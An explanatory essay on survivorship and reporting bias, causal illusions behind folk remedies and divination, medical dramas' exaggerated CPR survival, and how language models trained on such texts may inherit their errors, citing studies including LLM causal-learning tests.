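Researchers can measure survivorship bias in mutual funds, which invest pooled money for many people, because they can often find the past returns of funds that no longer exist. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 of them had disappeared, mostly through mergers and liquidations. These funds had performed about four percentage points a year worse than the survivors.

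The researchers also compared the funds' returns with those expected from the kinds of stocks they held. The full set of funds fell short by 0.15% a month and the survivors by 0.07%, or roughly 1.8% and 0.8% a year. Leaving out the closed funds would therefore hide more than half of the shortfall. The true bias is probably a little larger, since the researchers could find no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source.

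The bias grew with the length of the period, from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about one point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds seem to close after several poor years rather than one. A fund that did badly in 1994 might therefore still be open at the end of 1995, while one that did badly in 1975 had 20 years to close. In an earlier draft of the paper, Carhart (1997) cites other estimates of the bias, including 0.8 and 1.4 points a year and a range from zero to two.

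Fund mergers and closures are a weak filter compared with the others that shape the record. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US stock funds merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. A top fund was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to remain as a bottom one (90% against 77%). In psychology journals, supportive results may be as much as 30 times as likely to be published as unsupportive ones. Even a weak filter can matter to an investor, because an error of one percentage point a year compounds to about 16% over 15 years.

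Survivorship can also distort the pattern of results over time. Carhart and colleagues found that studying only survivors weakened the evidence that good funds stay good and bad funds stay bad. A fund that has a terrible year is more likely to remain in the data if it then recovers, so the survivors' histories contain too many comebacks. The same is probably true of founders' memoirs, where an early disaster is usually followed by a triumph because founders who never recovered didn't get book deals.

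Adding the closed funds back can slightly overcorrect. If a competent manager's fund closes after a run of bad luck, the luck has no time to even out, and the final record understates the manager's skill.

### Which kinds of writing record failure

Popular business books are especially prone to this bias because their authors choose which successes to write about and which shared features to emphasize. The bestseller *Good to Great*, for example, attributes the success of 11 companies to seven characteristics they had in common. Denrell points out to students that all successful executives brush their teeth, to show that a feature shared by successes may be just as common among failures.

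An author who presents only a few success stories can make a feature look typical of successes when most successes lack it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary population in which 6 of 17 successes have some feature and an even larger share of failures have it. An author who picks five of the successes can include four that have the feature. The paper's real example is Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion in *David and Goliath* that an extraordinarily high number of successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic. The evidence was a single survey of entrepreneurs with a 7% response rate.

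Lifchits and colleagues then tested whether readers correct for this kind of selection. They chose five billion-dollar companies, including Facebook and Spotify, that each had one founder who had graduated from college and another who had dropped out. Some participants saw the graduates, some saw the dropouts and the rest saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company, and received a $1 bonus if the person they chose had founded one. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had passed comprehension checks. Those who saw examples had to acknowledge that the researchers had picked the examples to fit one side.

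Among people who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. Around four fifths of the people who saw examples said they were at least "fairly confident", which suggests that most were betting on more than a slight hunch. They gave the examples a great deal of weight even though they knew about the selection.

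Many participants also made up reasons for their choice, though the researchers had offered none. Causal explanations favored graduates 85% of the time among people who had seen graduates, and 38% of the time among people who had seen dropouts. If readers of success stories invent explanations in the same way when they write, a biased set of true stories will lead to new texts with unsupported causal claims.

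Memoirs and advice posts probably have similar problems. Publishers want memoirs by people readers have heard of, and someone whose restaurant closed after a year is less likely to post advice on opening one. Remedies that spread through praise are selected in much the same way, because people they didn't help are less likely to recommend them.

Other kinds of writing exist because something went wrong. Investigators write accident reports after crashes, courts keep files on bankrupt companies, and users send bug reports when software breaks. These texts have the opposite bias, since few people write about an uneventful flight or a program that worked. Suppose a command works 99 times in 100, and users report one failure in ten but only one success in ten thousand. Ten thousand uses would produce ten reports of failure and about one of success. A reader who took the reports at face value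 would conclude that the command nearly always fails.

Some records include failures as well as successes. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses liver transplant data to examine whether surgical teams learn from failed operations, and finds little evidence that they do. Its simulations also suggest caution about the associations reported in earlier studies, so even records that include failures need careful analysis.

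When no complete record exists, readers can sometimes combine records of successes with records of failures. Lifchits and colleagues note that when success is very rare, researchers can deliberately collect many successes, add a random sample of failures and then correct for the different sampling rates. In the example with 1,000 firms, the success stories would describe 100 gamblers, and the bankruptcy files would show that all 400 failed firms had gambled too. This works only if the records of failure mention the practice in question. A bankruptcy file usually lists a company's debts and creditors, but not what time its founder started work.

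## Why useless remedies and superstitions keep a good record

Bankruptcy files can expose a bad business plan, but a useless remedy may leave few failures to find, because most people who take it get better anyway. Psychologists call it a causal illusion when someone believes that one thing causes another, though the second is equally likely with or without the first. People can form such a belief from complete and accurate information, and the ways they pass on advice can then keep it alive for centuries.

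### How one person comes to trust a useless remedy

When a cause has a real effect, people are fairly good at comparing what happens with and without it. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) write in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* that people reliably distinguish things that produce an outcome from things that prevent it in experiments that present cases one at a time. But when the outcome is equally likely with or without the supposed cause, people tend to rate that cause as at least somewhat effective.

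Suppose 100 people fall ill in each of two towns, and both towns have the same useless remedy. In one town the illness is mild and the remedy is popular, so 80 people recover and 80 take the remedy. In the other the illness is severe and few people know the remedy, so 20 recover and 20 take it.

| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Took nothing, recovered | Took nothing, did not recover | Contingency |
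|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness, popular remedy | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% − 80% = 0 |
| Severe illness, little-known remedy | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 20% − 20% = 0 |

In the town with the mild illness, 64 people took the remedy and got better, compared with four in the other town. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019) explain in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* that such coincidences seem to have a particularly strong influence on people's judgments, regardless of whether the remedy changes the chance of recovery. They describe a classic experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which pressing a button had no effect on a green light, but participants were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports the same effect when people see one case a day for 24 days, and also when the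 supposed cause makes the outcome less likely. Helena Matute and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2015, summed up the patient's reasoning as "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works."

Some of the measured illusion may come from the rating scale, as *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* argues in its title. Many experiments ask for a rating from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective), so participants can't answer that a remedy does harm. If guesses scattered evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone who guessed below zero had to answer 0, the average rating would be about 8. The experiments still seem to measure something real, since people who show a stronger illusion in the laboratory also tend to hold more superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs, as García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia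 (2025) note in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*.

Many illnesses clear up without treatment. Steen (1986), in *From Our Foreign Correspondent*, quotes an estimate by Carol MacCormack of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine that 90 to 95% of infections heal by themselves. If that rough figure is right, a useless remedy for infections would seem to work at least nine times in ten.

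A useless remedy can also seem to work on a complaint that never goes away, because less extreme measurements tend to follow unusually extreme ones. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's back pain averages 4 out of 10, and the correlation between one week's pain and the next is 0.5. On average, half of any departure from 4 disappears within a week. If she takes a herb when her pain reaches 8, her pain will average about 6 a week later, even if the herb does nothing.

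Keeping a diary might not help her. Her pain would usually fall after the weeks when she took the herb and, on average, rise slightly after the other weeks. The contingency between taking the herb and feeling better would be positive even though the herb does nothing, because she takes it when her pain is about to ease.

Prayers for rain can gain a good record in the same way. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) compares church records of prayers in the Spanish city of Murcia from 1600 to 1836 with the town council's separate records of notable rainfall. Notable rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed within the past month. In Murcia, the chance of rain increases as a dry spell goes on, and the church tended to pray during droughts and keep praying until rain fell. To tell whether prayer caused the rain, citizens would have needed to compare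 these droughts with equally long ones in which nobody prayed.

In other places, the chance of rain stays level or falls as a dry spell continues, so prayers there should have a worse record. The researchers looked up the customs of 1,208 ethnic groups and estimate that about 44% of groups living where the chance of rain rises during a dry spell have rain rituals, compared with 30% of groups elsewhere. People therefore seem more likely to adopt a ritual where the weather makes it look effective.

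### Why sick people may advertise the wrong treatments

Remedies also have to pass from person to person. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a treatment that sick people adopt after seeing someone else use it. They adopt it without judging whether it works, because they can't easily tell whether the other person has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. Once they use it themselves, they judge it by their own recovery, and the slower that is, the more likely they are to give the treatment up.

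In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the treatment only while they are ill. The average number of converts per user is then the rate at which a sick user wins people over, multiplied by the average time the user spends displaying the treatment:

converts per user = conversion rate / (recovery rate + rate of giving up + death rate).

A treatment can spread if this number is above one. People who use an effective treatment tend to recover sooner and so stop displaying it sooner, while people who use a useless one are more likely to give it up. Tanaka and colleagues assume that a sick user wins over others at a rate of 12 a year and that the illness normally lasts two months. The table uses those figures, with illustrative rates for how often users give up a treatment, and ignores deaths because they are rare.

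| Treatment | Length of illness | Recovery rate per year | Rate of giving up per year | Converts per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 months | 3 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Useless | 2 months | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Effective | 1 month | 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the useless treatment spreads and the other two barely replace the users they lose. Effective treatments do better if people keep displaying them after recovering, or if the illness recurs and gives people more chances to show what worked. Useless treatments do best when people rarely give up on a treatment, perhaps because it is traditional or took a long time to learn.

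Little direct evidence supports the model. Tanaka and colleagues mention folk cures such as a drink of rotting snakes for leprosy, but they didn't measure how any of them spread. They also acknowledge that language could weaken the effect, since people can ask others how a treatment went. The mechanism still seems plausible for online writing about long illnesses. Someone who has been ill for three years has had much more time to post about treatments than someone who recovered in a month and left the forum.

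People may stick with a bad solution even when they can see the results. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants using blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Each person made six attempts, saw a somewhat noisy score after each, and wrote advice for the next generation of players.

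When all the plants were grey, scores rose over the four generations. When the plants were colored, scores didn't improve significantly, and the most common solution was to match the nutrients to the plants' colors, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. In both versions, players usually chose to learn from the highest scorer, but those with colored plants tried fewer different solutions. Folk medicine has a similar idea in the old doctrine that a herb shaped like a body part can treat that part. In the experiment, the color-matching idea persisted even though no one hid any failures.

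### How divination survives its failures

Divination is the attempt to discover hidden facts or future events by supernatural means. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) studies divination among the Yi and the Wa in southwest China, who use it mostly to find the cause of an illness or misfortune. A Yi diviner may drop an egg yolk into water and read the bubbles to decide which animal the patient should sacrifice. A doubtful client can ask another diviner to check the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. The client repeats this procedure until the cracks are favorable, much as a researcher might keep trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

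Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, and only 9% said it never works. The high average is less surprising if most patients recover anyway, because most sacrifices made to heal them will then seem to have worked.

The researchers also simulated a population in which people form beliefs about a practice that succeeds 10% of the time. Each person starts with an expectation and updates it using personal experience, other people's reports and the sight of others using the practice. They don't consider how often the same result would have happened by chance. Beliefs were further from the truth when 30% or 60% of the failures went unreported. By the formula used for the remedy reviews, hiding 60% of failures makes a 10% success rate look like 22%.

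Besides hidden failures, initial optimism also caused error. Making the initial expectation more favorable raised the average belief from 11% to 34%, and experience couldn't remove this optimism because every new generation started with it again. People's behavior can also mislead their neighbors. Someone who doubts a diviner may still sacrifice a chicken because a cure would be worth far more than the chicken, and an onlooker may mistake the sacrifice for confidence in the diviner.

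Predictions of a baby's sex make the missing failures easier to measure, because a guess is right about half the time. In *The Psychology and Social Dynamics of Fetal Sex Prognostication in China*, Hong and Zinin found 114 such predictions in Chinese oracle bone inscriptions, dynastic histories, encyclopedias and local records. In the texts other than the oracle bones, more than 90% of the predictions are recorded as correct. If the diviners were guessing, about 90% of the failures must have gone unrecorded or been retold as successes. If nobody invented successes, a correct prediction was at least nine times as likely as a wrong one to be recorded in these texts.

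Some readers noticed the problem. Lü Zuqian, a 12th-century scholar, wrote that people had perhaps made tens of thousands of divinations during the 222 years covered by one famous chronicle, but that it recorded only some tens of successful ones. Readers could also mistakenly trust a useless method because it appeared alongside sound ones. A Chinese mathematics text from around the third to fifth century, whose other calculations were sound, explains how to predict a baby's sex by adding 49 to the months of pregnancy, subtracting the mother's age, and then taking away 1, 2, 3 and so on, with an odd remainder meaning a boy.

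The bias also appears without written records. Villagers in southwest China who recalled predictions from memory reported successes about 90% of the time. Hong and Zinin add that many people, including some well-educated ones, call a diviner who is right half the time "pretty good" because they expect a random guesser to do worse.

### When the worse treatment gets the better reviews

Online reviews can make a treatment look effective in much the same way. As well as the exaggerated weight losses in Atkins diet reviews, de Barra and colleagues studied 552 Amazon reviews of herbal and vitamin pills that are supposed to improve fertility. No strong evidence supports the pills. The researchers compared the reviewers with women in a German study that had tracked how long it took to conceive:

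| Menstrual cycle | Reviewers who conceived | Women in the study who conceived |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53% (100 of 190) | 38% (129 of 340) |
| Second | 43% (35 of 81) | 30% (63 of 211) |
| Third | 37% (21 of 57) | 26% (38 of 148) |

The difference in the third cycle was not statistically significant. If anything, the reviewers should have been less likely to conceive than the women in the study, who had learned to time intercourse and had no known fertility problems. Many reviewers had already been trying for a long time, typically a year among those who gave a figure. If both groups had the same chance of conceiving in the first cycle, women who conceived were about 1.8 times as likely to post a review as women who didn't. The filter was probably stronger than that, given the reviewers' difficulties, but it seems much weaker than the one for the Atkins diet.

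De Barra and colleagues also tested whether such exaggeration affects decisions. In one experiment, 100 people chose between two diets after reading three reviews of each. They strongly preferred a diet with ordinary Amazon reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match realistic results. Participants preferred diets with more positive reviews when the reported weight losses were similar, but larger reported losses made no difference when the reviews were equally positive.

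De Barra and colleagues proved that, for any treatment whose results vary, there could be a strictly worse one that looks better under some reporting bias. Reviews can therefore mislead people about which treatment is best, as well as about how well each one works. Suppose patients always report a great improvement, report a slight improvement half the time, and never report getting worse. Treatment A greatly helps half its patients and slightly helps the rest, while Treatment B greatly helps half and harms the rest. Treatment A is better, but only two thirds of its reports describe a great improvement, compared with all of Treatment B's.

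Doctors can make a similar mistake if they forget the patients who died. Bloodletting was especially dangerous for people who were already weak, so the patients who survived it could have looked healthier than those who had not been bled. This would have made a harmful treatment seem to work.

### Folk practices that work

Despite these problems, folk testimony contains real knowledge that we would lose by ignoring it. Artemisinin, one of the most important malaria drugs, originated in ancient Chinese medicine. De Barra and colleagues also mention Yoruba healers in West Africa, who used smallpox scabs to cause a mild infection that left people immune. Healers in India and China were using related techniques in the 17th century.

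People can follow a useful practice without knowing why it works. Bitter manioc, a staple root in parts of the Amazon, can release cyanide, and traditional cooks remove most of the poison by steps such as grating, soaking and heating. Trusting the recipe is safer than experimenting with it, because low doses can harm people slowly and a cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for a long time.

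Henrich argues more broadly in Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* that people often survive better by trusting inherited practices over their own intuitions. He extends this argument to divination, which may be useful if it stops people from following intuitions that would serve them worse. Divination would then have a real benefit even though the diviner's explanation of it is false.

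There is some evidence that traditional knowledge as a whole is good for people. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* describes studies of the Tsimane', who hunt and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. People who had more of the group's shared knowledge were better nourished and had healthier children. This is a correlation, and healthier people may have had more opportunity to learn. The studies also measured knowledge in general, so they can't show which remedies work.

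That requires testing, which users of traditional medicine often want. According to *Are we romanticizing traditional knowledge?*, indigenous people who have accepted a visiting researcher are interested in hearing whether their medicines work, but the researcher often can't tell them because nobody has collected the right data.

Until someone does, the kind of problem a practice addresses offers a clue. Tanaka and colleagues expect people to be better at finding good foods than good medicines, because hunger returns every day and anyone can see whether a method of getting food has worked. Manioc doesn't fit this rule well, because people learned to process it safely even though the harm from processing it badly can be slow to appear.

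### Testing language models for causal illusions

A benchmark of common misconceptions can show whether a language model repeats false beliefs from its training text. The model might also make the same mistake as Matute's patient when given new evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* with 1,000 medical cases in which the contingency was zero. Each case listed 20 to 100 patients and stated whether each had received the treatment and whether they had recovered. The model had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted only 0 as correct.

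| Model | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some cases involved real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and others used invented names, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder. The models rated the invented and unnamed treatments no lower than the real ones, and if anything slightly higher. They can't have learned from their training text that Glimber works, because the name is invented, but they may have learned a general expectation that medicines work.

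The test has several weaknesses. Carro and colleagues didn't give the same cases to people, so we don't know whether the models did worse than people would. The scale was awkward, since 50 meant "quite effective" and there was no rating for a harmful treatment. The models may also have tended to avoid extreme answers. Finally, the prompts told the models to reply with only a number, so the models couldn't count the patients in writing first.

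Zero is also a strict standard, because if a model's training data shows that paracetamol reduces fever, a few dozen patients are weak grounds for rating it at zero. In the one case the researchers printed in full, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine and half of them recovered, as did half of the other six. (Their summary of the case gives 80% for both groups, which is also a contingency of zero.) Six untreated patients are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But this uncertainty can't justify an average rating of 76, especially for medicines that don't appear in the training data.

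The developers have since replaced all three models. A current model that can reason before it answers should easily be able to count the patients in four groups and compare two rates, so these results are better evidence about the quick judgments of older models than about what models can do now.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested the three models on tasks closer to ordinary writing. Claude made causal claims in 17.5% of its headlines about meaningless correlations, Gemini in 28.9% and GPT-4o-Mini in 35.4%. A separate study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, so the models were not obviously worse than human writers.

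The 2024 paper also tested how models respond to personal testimony. Each prompt stated a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and added accounts from two believers. In one account, the bad luck seemed to begin before the mirror broke, and the other included a more plausible cause. The models then rated how likely bad luck was after someone broke a mirror, and the researchers concluded that the models were strongly biased. But 0 is not the right answer here either, because people who break mirrors have as much bad luck as anyone else. A good estimate would depend on how often people with intact mirrors have bad luck, and the testimonies came only from believers who had broken one.

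## What fiction gets wrong about cause and effect

People who blame their bad luck on a broken mirror are at least claiming that a real mirror broke, while a novelist who writes the same story is not. Developers train language models on a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis of about 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model, roughly a third of which were fiction.

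### True backgrounds and invented events

Fake reviews and novels both describe events that never happened, but only the fake reviewer wants people to believe they did. Novels also contain a lot of accurate information, and readers supply even more themselves. For example, readers assume that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, although none of the stories gives the number.

In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for deciding what is true in a story when the text doesn't say. Something is true in the story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact. Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, for example, because a third would be an unnecessary difference from our world. A second version of the rule takes the background from what people in the author's community openly believed, whether or not they were right.

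The two versions can disagree about cause and effect. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes an objection, discussed by Lewis, that the snake was a Russell's viper and couldn't have climbed one. Holmes was wrong if the background consists of the facts about snakes, but right if it consists of Victorian beliefs and Victorians thought that vipers climbed ropes. A reader who knows nothing about snakes may wrongly conclude that vipers can climb ropes.

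Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested that authors and readers may both understand that a story's general claims match what the author believes, even though the particular events are invented. Readers can then learn from a well-informed novelist, but the author may be mistaken or may abuse their trust. Lewis also warned that readers with "plenty of misleading evidence stored up" may believe a falsehood as soon as they read it in a story. For example, someone who has read hundreds of glowing reviews of a useless herb would see nothing odd in a novel where the herb cures the heroine.

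Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that readers should not treat statements in novels as ordinary testimony. A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* correctly dates the Fabian Society's split from an earlier group to 1884. Byatt relied on historical evidence, and would have written 1885 if the evidence had pointed to that year. Even so, Stokke thinks a reader with no other evidence would not be justified in believing the date, because novelists make so much up. Finding a claim in a novel is therefore a reason to doubt it, while merely hearing it from another person is not. Readers can overcome this doubt if they know, for instance, that the Fabian Society existed and that the book is a historical novel.

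Stock (2023) emphasizes in *Learning from fiction and theories of fictional content* that the same passage can help create a fictional world and give readers justified beliefs about the real one. Stokke can accept this, because he claims only that readers need some further evidence before they rely on the passage.

His argument covers what a novel's sentences communicate, and he takes no position on its broader lessons. *A Christmas Carol* suggests that greed leads to unhappiness, though no sentence in it says so. Much of what fiction teaches about cause and effect is similarly implied. A hospital drama can give viewers a strong impression of how often a treatment works without mentioning a success rate.

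### Survival on television

Writers with similar plots will tend to make similar errors about outcomes, because a plot depends on some outcomes more than others. These errors cancel out less than random ones would. The best-studied example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which rescuers press on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped.

*Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television* (Diem, Lantos and Tulsky, 1996) examined 97 episodes of three American programs, in which 60 patients received CPR. About three quarters survived the immediate emergency, compared with at most 40% in the medical literature. Two thirds seemed to survive until discharge, compared with at most 30%.

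These figures overstate what fiction contributed. One of the programs, *Rescue 911*, re-enacted real rescues and deliberately chose successful ones, so the survival of all 18 of its patients reflects survivorship bias in true stories. The researchers also assumed that 18 patients on *ER* went home, although the program never showed what became of them. In the two fictional dramas, 28 of the 42 patients survived the emergency, but only four definitely left the hospital alive, so the rate of survival to discharge could be anywhere from 10% to 52%.

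Other researchers have since made similar counts. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"* (Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) examines a recent drama known for its realism and compiles the earlier counts. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) covers four popular series. The table combines their figures with those from the two fictional dramas of the 1990s. It counts patients as leaving the hospital only if the program made that clear.

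| Where the patients were | Patients given CPR | Heart restarted | Known to have left the hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, 1994–95 | 42 | 67% | 10% |
| *ER*, 2001–09 | 136 | 38% | 5% |
| *Star Trek* | 96 | 12% | Not reported |
| *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* | 46 | 70% | 50% |
| Four Chinese dramas, 2015–23 | 39 | 51% | 18% |
| *The Pitt*, first two seasons | 16 | 56% | 38% |
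| Real US hospitals | 235,560 | 70% | 22% |

Television doctors are no better at restarting hearts than the real doctors in this hospital registry. Television looked less realistic when researchers at the University of Southern California studied *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*, because they put the real success rate at around 37%, according to USC's *CPR*. The difference is now in survival after the heart restarts. Most of the real patients whose hearts restart still die in the hospital, while about 70% of those on the two shows recover enough to go home.

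Survival rates also vary widely between programs. Characters on *Star Trek* rarely survive, perhaps because a death quickly shows that a planet is dangerous. In the Chinese dramas that Zhou and Feng studied, 18% of patients who received CPR survived long term, or 33% if the six with unknown outcomes all lived. The 18% is within the 9% to 20% range they cite for Chinese hospitals, which also covers everyone who received CPR. Zhou and Feng report a higher rate, 35%, because they count only the 20 patients who survived the emergency, seven of whom survived long term.

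The best evidence of exaggeration comes from a study that separated arrests caused by illness from those caused by injury. Bitter, Patel and Hinyard (2021), in *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas*, examined 106 resuscitations in *Chicago Med*, *Code Black* and *Grey's Anatomy*, and counted the patients who survived without severe brain damage:

| Cause of the cardiac arrest | Good recovery on television | Good recovery in reality |
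|---|---|---|
| Illness | 32% | 6.9% |
| Injury | 29% | 3.2% |

The odds of a good recovery are exaggerated about sixfold for illness and twelvefold for injury. Selective reporting would have the same effect if people were six or twelve times as likely to report a good recovery as any other outcome.

Real patients were about twice as likely to recover well when their hearts stopped through illness as when they stopped through injury, but on television the cause made almost no difference. The numbers are small, but this is what one would expect if writers chose outcomes to suit the plot. Age may explain some of the gap, because television patients are much younger. Only 8.5% of the characters whose hearts stopped through illness were 65 or older, compared with about half of real patients.

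Television also rarely shows partial recoveries. In the registry that Bitter and colleagues used for illness, more than a quarter of the survivors had severe disabilities, but *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* found that 25 of 26 surviving characters recovered well. Diem and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the 1990s, when television patients nearly always either recovered fully or died. A character who spends months learning to speak again is hard to fit into an episode. A viewer deciding whether an elderly parent should receive CPR would therefore get a poor idea of both the chance of survival and what survival might be like.

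### What people learn from stories they know are invented

Experiments with written stories suggest that people find it difficult to ignore the medicine in a drama, even when they know that the patients are actors. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing information about the real world and tested their general knowledge a little later. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, even when it contradicted fairly well-known facts.

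Marsh and Fazio then tried three ways of preventing this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). First, they warned students that the stories contained errors, which made no difference. Next, they warned everyone and wrote the stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level, since an easier story should leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes. This didn't help either. In the third experiment, readers had to check for errors after every sentence. They then repeated fewer errors on the test, but Dreyer (2013) notes that they still gave 5% of the errors they had noticed as answers. (Researchers have since tried something similar with language models, by fine-tuning them on texts labelled as fiction.)

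Stokke's argument is about what readers ought to believe, and these experiments show that they often believe more than they should. *Fictional Persuasion Transparency and the Aim of Belief* considers one possible explanation, that readers take a story's background to be the author's own testimony. That would be sensible if authors usually got the background right. In Marsh, Balota and Roediger's *Learning facts from fiction*, stories with correct facts helped both younger and older adults answer more questions correctly, but the same habit led healthy older adults to repeat false facts from stories.

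An error in a story can also affect beliefs about things the story never stated. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) used stories containing true or false statements that readers could combine with other details to infer something new. Both kinds of statement affected what people remembered about related matters. A false statement about what a drug does might therefore also lead readers to false beliefs about who should take it.

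Beliefs from fiction may grow stronger with time. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported an experiment in which 81 people read either a story containing false claims about the real world or an unrelated story. The false claims changed readers' beliefs immediately, and the effect was larger in a group tested two weeks later. One possible reason is that readers forget a claim's source sooner than the claim itself. According to a theory described in *Memory of fictional information* (2023), people keep fact and fiction apart partly by linking each memory of fiction to the idea that it came from fiction. Without that link, they will come to treat the claim as something they know.

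These experiments mostly tested single facts, though, and a belief about how often CPR works probably builds up over many episodes. The evidence for this gradual effect is weaker. Zhou and Feng cite a finding that people who watch medical dramas every week give the highest estimates of survival after CPR, and people who never watch them give the lowest. The dramas may mislead viewers, or people who are optimistic about medicine may enjoy watching them. Bitter and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public put survival above 40% to 50%, but say there is little evidence on whether patients use television dramas when they make medical decisions.

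### What novels may teach correctly

Fiction is likely to be more reliable about people than about medicine. Few readers have seen anyone receive CPR, but all have seen an argument, so they are much more likely to notice if a novelist gets an argument wrong. Lewis thought fiction could even lead readers to new truths. They may have plenty of evidence for a general claim about human behavior without having put it into words, and a story in which the claim is obviously true can make them recognize it.

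Roland and So tested what novels add to a language model's training. They used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, which learns by guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one copy on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly popular genres such as romance and fantasy. They then tested both on text that neither had seen:

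| Training text | Hidden words guessed in Wikipedia | Hidden words guessed in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

Training on novels helped the model predict other novels, as expected. It also made the model better at predicting about two dozen words in Wikipedia, even though the model was trained on less of Wikipedia. Many of these words concern people and what they say, think or might do, such as "she", "asks", "know", "want" and "could". The model became worse at predicting some first names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie", so it seems to have learned more about how to keep track of a person through a text than about who particular people are.

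Roland and So also looked for the passages whose predictability the novels had increased most, taking one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character. In one, a man clenches his jaw, and the woman watching him takes it as a sign that he wants to argue. A reader could learn from this that wanting to argue can cause someone to clench their jaw, which is probably true.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether models learn false expectations from novels. Roland and So tested which words the models predicted, but didn't test either model's predictions about what would happen if someone took an action. BERT is also old and very small by current standards, and a much larger model might learn the same things about people from other text. Wikipedia also contains many plot summaries, so the comparison was not entirely free of fiction.

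Even where novels portray people accurately, they are selective about which events they show. Nearly all of the 50 passages came from turning points or climaxes, such as a fight or a reconciliation. Novelists tend to skip the arguments that change nothing. A model could therefore learn correctly from novels that a clenched jaw means anger, but greatly overestimate how often an angry conversation ends in a declaration of love.

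## The view that models inherit the errors of their texts

The simplest view is that language models inherit the distortions of their training texts, including medical dramas and romance novels. Pretraining rewards only predicting text, so on this view a model must take its expectations from what people write.

### Why a common falsehood is a good prediction

Suppose that 1,000 texts contain the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have". In 700 of them the next words are "seven years of bad luck", and in the other 300 they are "a mess to clean up". During pretraining the model gives each continuation a probability, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gives the superstition a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

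−0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7, the superstition's share of the texts. A model that gave the superstition only a 10% probability, because it is false, would have an average penalty of 1.64, and training would raise that probability towards 70%. If the finished model always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat the superstition every time.

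The penalty is an average over texts, so unrecorded events don't affect it. Thousands of people may have broken a mirror and then had seven ordinary years, but their experience counts only if some of them wrote about it.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training texts make it highly probable. They contrast this with an ordinary mistake. When they asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 (the product is 152,643). A larger model should make fewer mistakes like this. But it should repeat popular falsehoods more often, because it is better at predicting what people write.

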